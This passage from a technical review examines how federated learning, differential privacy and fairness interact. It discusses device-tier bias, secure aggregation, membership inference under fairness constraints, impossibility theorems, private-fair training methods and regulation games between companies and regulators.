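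In the capital, 22% of phones were in the bottom tier, compared with 41% in national data from 2022 grouped into similar tiers. A company that tested its system only in the capital could therefore underestimate how many people it would exclude elsewhere.

The researchers then trained a federated model to predict where a phone would go next. Balancing the tiers when choosing participants improved their measure of fairness by up to 34.5% without reducing accuracy. FedProx, a method that stops each phone's copy from drifting too far from the shared model, improved the same measure by 21.5% and doesn't require data on which phone each person uses. The study had no personal information about the owners, so it can't show whether either method narrowed gaps by age, sex or income.

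*FLOSS* (2025) treats slow devices and people who opt out as the same problem, because both leave some kinds of users out of the data more than others. It corrects for these gaps using details from sign-up, such as age and device type. This can improve fairness in some cases, but users who decline to share their data must still give the server enough information about themselves to correct for their absence.

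A server can also stop waiting for slow devices and use each update as it arrives. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (Mohammadi, Symeonidis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five small computers that learned to recognise emotions in speech recordings of 91 actors. All five had similar data, so any differences came from the hardware. Each computer clipped its gradients and added noise.

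Training was up to ten times faster than when the server waited for every device. But the fastest devices sent 6–10 times as many updates as the slowest, which raised their privacy loss up to fivefold. The slowest devices lost more accuracy, partly because the server gives late updates less weight. An update that was three steps late counted a quarter as much as a fresh one. If this carries over to phones, people with new phones would give up more privacy, while people with old ones would get a model that works less well for them. Five devices are too few to estimate how large the effect would be.

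### Auditing updates the server can't see

An update can reveal a lot about its sender, so many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of all the updates. In a simplified version, two phones agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the server can't read either update but still gets the correct sum. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), practical versions still work when some phones drop out.

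This also hides information that an auditor needs, because the server can't examine older users' updates or compare them with everyone else's, and it usually doesn't know which users are older. Each phone can measure how well the model works for its owner, but reporting that result with the owner's age group would reveal both.

Juarez and Korolova solve this with local differential privacy. The phone randomises the owner's group. If the reported group is false, the phone replaces the accuracy score with zero, so on average the score adds nothing to the wrong group's total. The phone then randomises the score too. The server adds up the scores for each reported group and corrects for the known amount of noise.

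The table shows the smallest ε that keeps the error in the measured gap within a given limit 99% of the time, using the better of the two versions.

| Phones | ε for an error of at most 0.1 | ε for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 17.89 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 6.32 |
| 10 million | 0.21 | 1.86 |
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Google and Apple have enough users for a precise audit with strong privacy, but a watch company with 100,000 customers could detect only very large gaps. These figures are cautious, and a smaller ε was enough in the researchers' simulation. The error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of users. A company that repeats the audit on the same people after each update also has to add up the privacy budgets of all the audits.

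### Fairness when each phone has one owner

Many federated fairness methods assume that each participant holds data about several groups. *FairFed* (2021) adjusts each participant's weight in the averaged model using fairness results that participants calculate locally. In a test on stress data from hospital workers' wearables, the participants were occupational groups such as day-shift and night-shift nurses, each with men and women. A phone that holds only its owner's data can't calculate a gap between men and women.

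Newer methods can have the same limitation. *FedFACT* (2025) tests its method with only two participants on Compas and five on the other datasets, so that each has enough data to estimate fairness. This setup is realistic for a few hospitals or banks, but not for millions of phones.

*CurvFed* (Sharma, Roy and Salekin, 2024) works with one person per device and needs no group labels. Like Flare, by the same researchers, it penalises models whose errors rise sharply when their parameters change slightly. The server then accounts for this sensitivity when it combines the models. The table compares CurvFed with FedAvg when each participant holds one person's data. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates, which is one part of equalized odds.

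| Data | People | F1: FedAvg → CurvFed | Gap in points: FedAvg → CurvFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress from a wristband | 48 | 76.2% → 73.1% | 38.2 → 23.5 |
| Activities from body-worn motion sensors | 18 | 87.1% → 82.4% | 45.4 → 41.8 |
| Gestures from Wi-Fi signals | 12 | 84.3% → 79.3% | 44.1 → 38.2 |
| Children's speech | 76 | 77.0% → 76.4% | 10.8 → 5.4 |

CurvFed narrowed the gap on all four datasets but also reduced the F1 score on all four. It had improved both measures for stress and activities when each participant held data from several people, so its results look weaker in the setting closest to real phones. The remaining gaps are large but may partly reflect chance, because with 18 people and about four men to every woman, one woman who moves unusually can change the result substantially.

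CurvFed also doesn't provide differential privacy. The server learns each participant's model, error and sensitivity, which is more than secure aggregation would reveal.

### Is data private if it never leaves the phone?

Federated learning, which companies often present as a way to train models without collecting data, keeps raw readings on the device but sends the server updates that can contain the same information. Suppose a simple model multiplies a person's resting heart rate and daily steps by adjustable weights and adds a constant. For a single record, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times that input, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself. If the phone sends gradients of 124, 14,800 and 2, the server can divide the first two by the third to recover a heart rate of 62 and a step count of 7,400.

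Larger models and updates based on many records make this harder, but Zaman and colleagues list reconstruction and membership inference among the attacks that remain possible. Federated learning alone offers no formal guarantee against them.

Secure aggregation would hide the three numbers in a total, but *The Federation Strikes Back* warns that the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that combine several rounds. For example, subtracting one round's total from another's may reveal something about a phone that took part in only one of them. The finished model can leak information too, so a company that wants a guarantee also needs differential privacy, which can reduce accuracy for some groups.

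Even a system that leaked nothing during training could be intrusive in use. An insurer could send its trained model to a driver's phone, which would calculate a risk score from her trips and return only the price. The insurer would never see her trip log, but she would still pay more for working nights, and the insurer might infer from the price that she does.

Unequal error rates can also make one group lose more privacy than others. Juarez and Korolova give the example of a voice assistant that mistakes ordinary speech for its wake word more often in one group. Each false activation can send a recording to the company's servers, so that group loses more privacy even if the wake-word model was trained on data that stayed on people's devices.

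## Can one model be both private and fair?

If a voice assistant records one group by mistake more often than others, reducing its errors for that group improves both fairness and privacy. But equalising error rates can reveal information about the people whose data trained the model, and the group it is meant to help may lose the most privacy.

### How a fairness constraint can expose people

Membership inference usually works because models make smaller errors on records they were trained on. An attacker who has someone's record runs it through the model and guesses "member" if the error is below a threshold. A correct guess can itself harm the person by revealing a diagnosis, for example if a developer trained the model on people with Parkinson's disease.

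Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether fairness constraints make such attacks easier. They generated 2,500 artificial records and trained neural networks on half of them. A minority group made up 20% of the records, and 10% of its members had the unfavourable outcome, so the training data contained only about 25 minority members with that outcome.

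An ordinary network classified only half of these 25 people correctly. Chang and Shokri then required equalized odds, so the error rate for these people had to match the rate for majority members with the same outcome. With so few examples, a network can meet this requirement by memorising them instead of learning a pattern that also fits new people.

| | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
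| Gap in error rates, training data | 37.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Gap in error rates, new data | 43.0 points | 27.5 points |
| Attacker's accuracy, smallest subgroup | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Attacker's accuracy, other three subgroups | 52.2–52.8% | 51.6–53.4% |

The constraint almost eliminated the gap on the training data but removed only about a third of it on new data. The smallest subgroup therefore lost privacy in return for a much smaller gain in fairness than the training results suggested. For one record, the attacker's accuracy rose from 63% to 93%.

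These figures probably overstate the risk, because Chang and Shokri chose the best threshold for each subgroup knowing who was in the training data. With 25 members and 25 non-members, the best threshold would look about 58% accurate even if the model leaked nothing. But this bias affects both models equally, so it doesn't explain the rise from 61.8% to 69.2%.

### Five corrections compared

Other researchers have found that fairness constraints don't always increase exposure. Ferry and colleagues describe work that traces unequal exposure to overfitting. A group is more exposed if the model's outputs for the group's training records differ more from those for new members of the group. In experiments, fairness constraints sometimes reduced the differences in exposure between groups, sometimes increased them and sometimes created new ones.

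Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, compared five corrections on six standard datasets and on artificial data like Chang and Shokri's. The effect on membership inference depended on the correction and the type of model:

- The method Chang and Shokri had used generally reduced the risk for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly for single trees and neural networks.
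- Reweighting the training examples reduced the risk slightly for single trees and neural networks.
- Adding synthetic records helped on two datasets but not consistently on the others.
- Changing the input data to weaken its link with the protected trait sometimes raised the risk and sometimes lowered it.
- Adjusting a finished model's predictions brought the attacker close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but changed the groups' accuracy unpredictably.

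The corrections changed overall accuracy by only 1–3%, but accuracy for individual subgroups shifted by up to 33 points.

The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every correction. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's output is inversely proportional to the size of the person's group. Removing one person from a group of 25 removes 4% of the information about that group, compared with 0.2% for a group of 500. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each group mostly from that group's members.

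Differential privacy reduced the attacker's accuracy to 48–52% for almost every subgroup. But it also changed how accurate the models were for different people. The table shows how much differential privacy changed a random forest's accuracy, in percentage points, without any fairness correction.

| Dataset and trait | Unfavourable outcome: disadvantaged group | Unfavourable outcome: advantaged group | Favourable outcome: disadvantaged group | Favourable outcome: advantaged group |
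|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Compas, race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Medical spending, race | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

Suleymanov and colleagues call the subgroups that lost accuracy "privileged", but by their definitions these are the people with favourable outcomes in both groups. The private models seem to have predicted the unfavourable outcome for many more people, whatever their group. This can improve fairness scores, as it did in the earlier DP-SGD tests on Adult, but only because the model has become less useful for both groups.

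A moderate privacy budget can also fail to make a model either private or fair. On Compas, white defendants with the favourable outcome were a small subgroup. At ε = 5, the attacker's success rate against them was still above 52% with all five corrections, and the model's accuracy on them fell by up to 49 points at the moderate budgets tested.

### The same ε protects some people less

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee uses one ε for everyone, calculated as if each person's gradient always reached the clipping bound. Many people have much shorter gradients, so they influence the model less and have more privacy than the stated ε guarantees. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated a separate ε for each training example from the length of its gradients during training.

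Examples with larger errors tend to have larger gradients, and so a higher ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, the average ε was 44.2% higher for the class with the lowest accuracy than for the class with the highest. If the most accurate class had an ε of 2, the least accurate would have an ε of 2.88, which raises the limit on what an attacker can learn from a factor of 7.4 to a factor of 18.

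Those classes are kinds of objects and animals, not groups of people. But when Yu and colleagues trained a model to recognise gender in face photos, the average ε for the race with the lowest accuracy was 35.1% higher than for the race with the highest. The group for which the model was least accurate therefore also had weaker privacy on average. The guarantee still held because nobody's ε exceeded the stated limit, but that limit doesn't show the difference between groups.

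### Why a perfect guarantee of both is impossible

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, studied whether a single model could satisfy both requirements. They stated that no training method can meet all three of these conditions:

- It satisfies pure differential privacy, meaning that δ = 0.
- It always produces a model with exactly equal true-positive rates in both groups. This is called equal opportunity and is one half of equalized odds.
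- It is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.

Suppose a lender's training method can choose the rule "approve anyone who earns over $40,000". In dataset 1, 10 people in group A and 10 in group B repaid their loans, and all 20 earn more than $40,000. The rule approves them all, so the true-positive rate is 100% in both groups.

Dataset 2 contains one more person, a member of group B who earns $30,000 and also repaid. The rule rejects her, so group B's true-positive rate drops to 10/11, or 91%. A method that guarantees exact fairness must therefore never choose this rule on dataset 2.

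But suppose the method chooses the rule on dataset 1 with probability 30%. The datasets differ by only one person, so differential privacy at ε = 1 requires the method to choose the rule on dataset 2 with probability at least 0.3/e, or 11%. That probability can't also be zero, so the method can't choose the rule on dataset 1 either, even though the rule is perfectly fair there.

Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* extends this argument to every rule that doesn't treat everyone the same. For any such rule, one can construct a dataset on which it is very unfair. That dataset may differ from the lender's in many records, but a chain of datasets connects the two, each differing from the next by one record, and the probability of choosing the rule can't drop to zero at any step. The only rules left are to approve everyone or to approve no one.

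Agarwal also found an error in the original proof. Cummings and colleagues had constructed a dataset on which a model was supposed to be unfair, but the model's true-positive rates on it were equal. Agarwal's proof supports their conclusion and extends it to demographic parity, equalized odds and approximate versions of these criteria.

*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some distributions of data, even without any privacy requirement, a model that satisfies exact equal opportunity can't be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

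### What approximate fairness allows

Exact fairness is fragile because one record can break it. If the lender accepts a gap of 5 points, it takes several records to make a fair rule unfair, and the probability of choosing the rule can fall with each of them. After k changes, pure differential privacy requires only that it be at least

0.3 × e^(−kε).

With ε = 1 and 100 changes, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Agarwal's theorem still applies, because the probability isn't zero, but no lender needs to worry about an event that rare. The theorem rules out certainty that the model will be fair, but it doesn't rule out a very high probability that it will be.

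Allowing a small δ often removes even that obstacle. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that the impossibility result doesn't contradict methods that combine equalized odds with a positive δ. In the lender's case, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the probability of choosing the rule can fall to zero after 11 changes.

The rule must still count as fair after the first 10 changes, which is much harder if the group is small. If 1,000 members of group B repaid and the rule approved them all, adding 10 rejected people who also repaid lowers the true-positive rate by 1 point. If only 50 repaid, the rate falls by 17 points. The lender must therefore tolerate a much larger gap when it has little data on a group.

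Ferry and colleagues describe how Cummings and colleagues achieved approximate fairness. Their method gives each possible model a score that adds its error to its unfairness, then chooses one at random with probability proportional to

exp(−ε × score / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one record can change the score. Suppose a fair model scores 0.2 and an unfair one 0.4. If Δ is 0.02, which is roughly right for a group with 50 repayers, then at ε = 1 the method is about 150 times as likely to choose the fair model. With 10 repayers, Δ is about 0.1 and the fair model is less than three times as likely.

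Scoring every possible model takes far too long for most uses, so Cummings and colleagues also developed a faster method. One algorithm repeatedly reduces the model's error while another raises the penalty on the largest unfairness, and both satisfy differential privacy.

The compromise is harder when data have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of people or cases. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved in *How unfair is private learning?* that a private model trained on such data can't be accurate overall and also achieve higher accuracy for minority subgroups. Accepting lower overall accuracy can make the model fair even under strict privacy.

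### Training for both aims

The most common approach adds a fairness penalty to the error that training minimises:

error + λ × unfairness.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ makes the model fairer but usually less accurate.

The developer also has to decide whether to protect only the trait or the whole record. Protecting only the trait means that changing one person's recorded sex, for example, has little effect on the model. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, only the penalty depends on it, so only the penalty needs noise. Protecting the whole record requires noise in both parts, but it also hides the person's other data and whether they took part.

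When the error and the penalty both need noise, they share the privacy budget. If a developer has ε = 1 and uses 0.8 for the error and 0.2 for the penalty, the penalty needs four times as much Laplace noise as the error for the same sensitivity. Ferry and colleagues describe a method that adds more noise to the terms involving the protected trait. This protects the trait better and weakens its link with the predictions, which can make the model fairer.

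Jagielski and colleagues proposed two early methods in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019). One adjusts a finished model's predictions but needs each person's trait whenever it makes a decision. The other needs the trait only during training, so it better suits a company that can't ask every customer about theirs.

According to Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, earlier methods had no proof that training would converge when each step used only a small batch of data, as it does for most large models. Their own method has such a proof. It measures unfairness by

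Σ P(ŷ, s)² / (P(ŷ) × P(s)) − 1,

where ŷ is the prediction, s is the group and the sum covers every combination of the two. The result is zero only under demographic parity. For the insurance example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of group A and 65% of group B get a discount, it is 0.028. If everyone in A and no one in B got one, it would be 1.

A small batch gives a biased estimate of this quantity, so Lowy and colleagues rewrote it using a table of helper numbers. Each training step works as follows:

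1. Draw a random batch.
2. Adjust the model to reduce its error and the penalty, adding noise to the part that depends on the trait.
3. Adjust the helper numbers, again with noise, so that they measure the model's current unfairness more accurately.

Lowy and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the combined objective. The remaining slope, squared, is on average at most proportional to

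√(max(p, kl) × ln(1/δ)) / (εn),

where p is the number of parameters, k the number of groups, l the number of possible predictions and n the number of records. Halving ε therefore has the same effect on this limit as halving the amount of data. The proof does not guarantee any particular level of accuracy or fairness.

The method also needs more noise when one group is small. If the smallest group is 1% of the data, the noise must be about seven times as large as when two groups are equal in size.

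Lowy and colleagues tested their method on four standard datasets, with values of ε from 0.5 to 9. They report that, at the same accuracy, it violated demographic parity about 80% less on average than an earlier method by Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, and violated equalized odds 97% less on average.

They also trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to estimate age from face photos while treating five racial groups equally. It learned successfully, whereas earlier methods often gave everyone the same answer. However, this required an ε between 10 and 100, which guarantees very little privacy.

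### An adversary and a fairness penalty

*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, May 2026) combines a fairness penalty with the kind of adversarial filter that DySan uses. The filter hides people's sex, and the penalty grows with the difference between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. During training, an algorithm gives more weight to whichever goal is furthest from being met: accuracy, fairness or privacy.

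"Privacy" here means that sex is hard to guess, so the method provides no differential privacy and doesn't necessarily prevent membership inference. The table shows the results on five standard datasets.

| Dataset | Parity gap in the original outcomes | Parity gap in the predictions | Accuracy | Attacker's accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5 points | 1.6 points | 83.2% | 67.2% |
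| Compas | 14.1 | 3.6 | 67.1% | 54.8% |
| Gender pay gap | 14.6 | 1.4 | 91.7% | 65.4% |
| German credit | 7.5 | 2.7 | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| Medical spending | 11.9 | 12.6 | 97.6% | 57.2% |

The method had the highest accuracy on four of the five datasets and the smallest parity gap on a different set of four. On medical spending, it didn't reduce the gap. A model that is right 97.6% of the time reproduces almost all the original outcomes, including the difference between men and women.

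The privacy figures are harder to interpret. Ekanayake and colleagues treat 50% attacker accuracy as ideal, but about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "man" would be right about as often as their attacker was. In Compas, where 80.9% are men, the attacker was right about 80% of the time against two simpler methods that add noise to the data. The researchers count this as poor privacy, but always guessing "man" would do as well.

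The results also cover only five runs from 50 settings, the most accurate of those that met or came closest to meeting set limits on unfairness and privacy loss, so they look better than a typical run would. Demographic parity didn't ensure equal treatment of people with the same outcome. On the gender pay data, the true-positive rates of men and women differed by 33 points. The researchers also report an equalized odds gap of only 8 points, which is impossible under the usual definition.

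### Would this work for sensor data?

Almost none of these methods has been tried on sensor data or users' posts. Chang and Shokri, Suleymanov and colleagues, and Ekanayake and colleagues used artificial data or standard tabular datasets. Yu and colleagues' main results come from photos, and Lowy and colleagues used tabular data and face photos.

The likely exception is Parkinsons, one of Lowy and colleagues' four datasets. It probably consists of measurements from voice recordings that patients made at home. The researchers used it to predict how severe patients' symptoms were, and their method left a smaller gap between men and women than earlier methods did.

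If each patient's sex appears in many rows, protecting one record at a time would be weak protection, as it is for watch readings. Protecting only a trait such as sex would also do little for people who wear a watch, since their readings can reveal it. A watch company would therefore need to protect each person's whole set of readings.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

A developer can train many models with different values of ε and different limits on unfairness, then discard any model that another matches or beats on accuracy, fairness and privacy. The remaining models form a frontier, on which improving one of the three makes at least one of the others worse. The numbers below are invented.

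| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 12 points | 8 |
| Q | 81% | 4 points | 8 |
| R | 79% | 10 points | 1 |
| S | 75% | 4 points | 1 |
| T | 74% | 6 points | 3 |

S is better than T in every respect, so nobody should choose T. The choice among the other four depends on whose interests count most. A company that profits from accurate predictions would prefer P. Customers in the disadvantaged group might prefer Q, while people whose data trained the model might prefer R or S. The customers may not be the people whose data was used, for instance when a company trains a model on volunteers and uses it on customers. If the company makes the choice, other people bear many of the drawbacks.

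In *FAIRPLAI*, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) argue that people should make this choice openly instead of leaving it to an algorithm. Decision-makers give their system a fairness criterion, a maximum gap, a privacy level and a minimum accuracy. "Strict" fairness means a gap of at most 3 points, and "strong" privacy means an ε between 0.5 and 1. The system selects the most accurate model that meets these requirements and records the reasons for the choice so others can check it later.

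At ε = 1, FAIRPLAI met its targets on three of five standard datasets. On student grades, the parity gap was 6 points, above the limit of 5. On diabetes data, FAIRPLAI missed its targets for both the parity gap and accuracy.

The results on the Adult dataset are inconsistent. Sanchez and colleagues reported 82% accuracy at ε = 1 in their test of the targets, but 51% when they compared a fair and private model with an ordinary one. When they varied ε, accuracy ranged from 54% to 68%, which is worse than always predicting a low income.

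Moving along the frontier toward more privacy can also reduce both accuracy and fairness. On Compas, strengthening privacy from ε = 10 to ε = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 86% to 81% and widened the parity gap from 7 points to 24.

Comparing the options also uses up some of the privacy budget, as tuning does. If a company trained one model at each of the five values of ε that Sanchez and colleagues tested and showed decision-makers all the results, the total budget could reach 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5 + 10 = 16.6. Using public data or data from people who agreed to this purpose would avoid most of that privacy loss.

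In a test of its wording, the system translated 86% of plain-language requests correctly in every respect, and participants matched technical settings to the right explanation 91% of the time. People often confused "strict" with "moderate" fairness. Sanchez and colleagues have not yet run larger studies with regulators and the people affected. Their system lets experts, policymakers or managers choose, so customers have a say only if someone invites them.

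### Regulators and companies as players in a game

Even a well-chosen point on the frontier is useless if the company later moves away from it. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model this as a repeated game between a company that wants accuracy, a regulator responsible for fairness and another responsible for privacy. The regulators announce a maximum gap and a maximum ε. The company trains a model, the regulators measure it, and they can fine the company in proportion to how far it exceeds each limit. The company then chooses its next model to minimise

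error + the cost of the fines.

Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with face photos and handwritten digits, not sensor readings or posts. When the regulators set limits but no fines, the company eventually broke the fairness or privacy limit in all four simulations, because doing so made its model more accurate.

The results also depended on whether the company or the regulators moved first. When the company chose a model before the regulators set limits, accuracy was about 5 points higher and the parity gap about 2 points larger than when the regulators went first. The privacy budget was higher by 4, which multiplies the limit on what an attacker can learn by about 55. In these simulations, waiting to see what companies build before setting limits therefore reduced privacy much more than fairness.

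A fine has to cancel out what the company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose raising ε from 2 to 6 makes a model 5 points more accurate, and each point is worth $1 million to the company. A fine of $1 million per unit of ε would total $4 million, so the company would still gain $1 million by breaking the limit. At $1.5 million per unit, the fine would total $6 million, and the company would lose $1 million. A much larger fine might persuade the company not to offer the product at all.

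Regulators don't know exactly how much accuracy is worth to a company, but they can estimate the frontier with their own data on the same task and raise the fines if the company still exceeds the limits. Privacy is harder to measure than fairness. A regulator can test a finished model for unfairness on a sample of people, but Yaghini and colleagues note that the model's ε is difficult to estimate without access to the training procedure. To enforce a privacy limit, regulators would therefore need to inspect how companies train their models.
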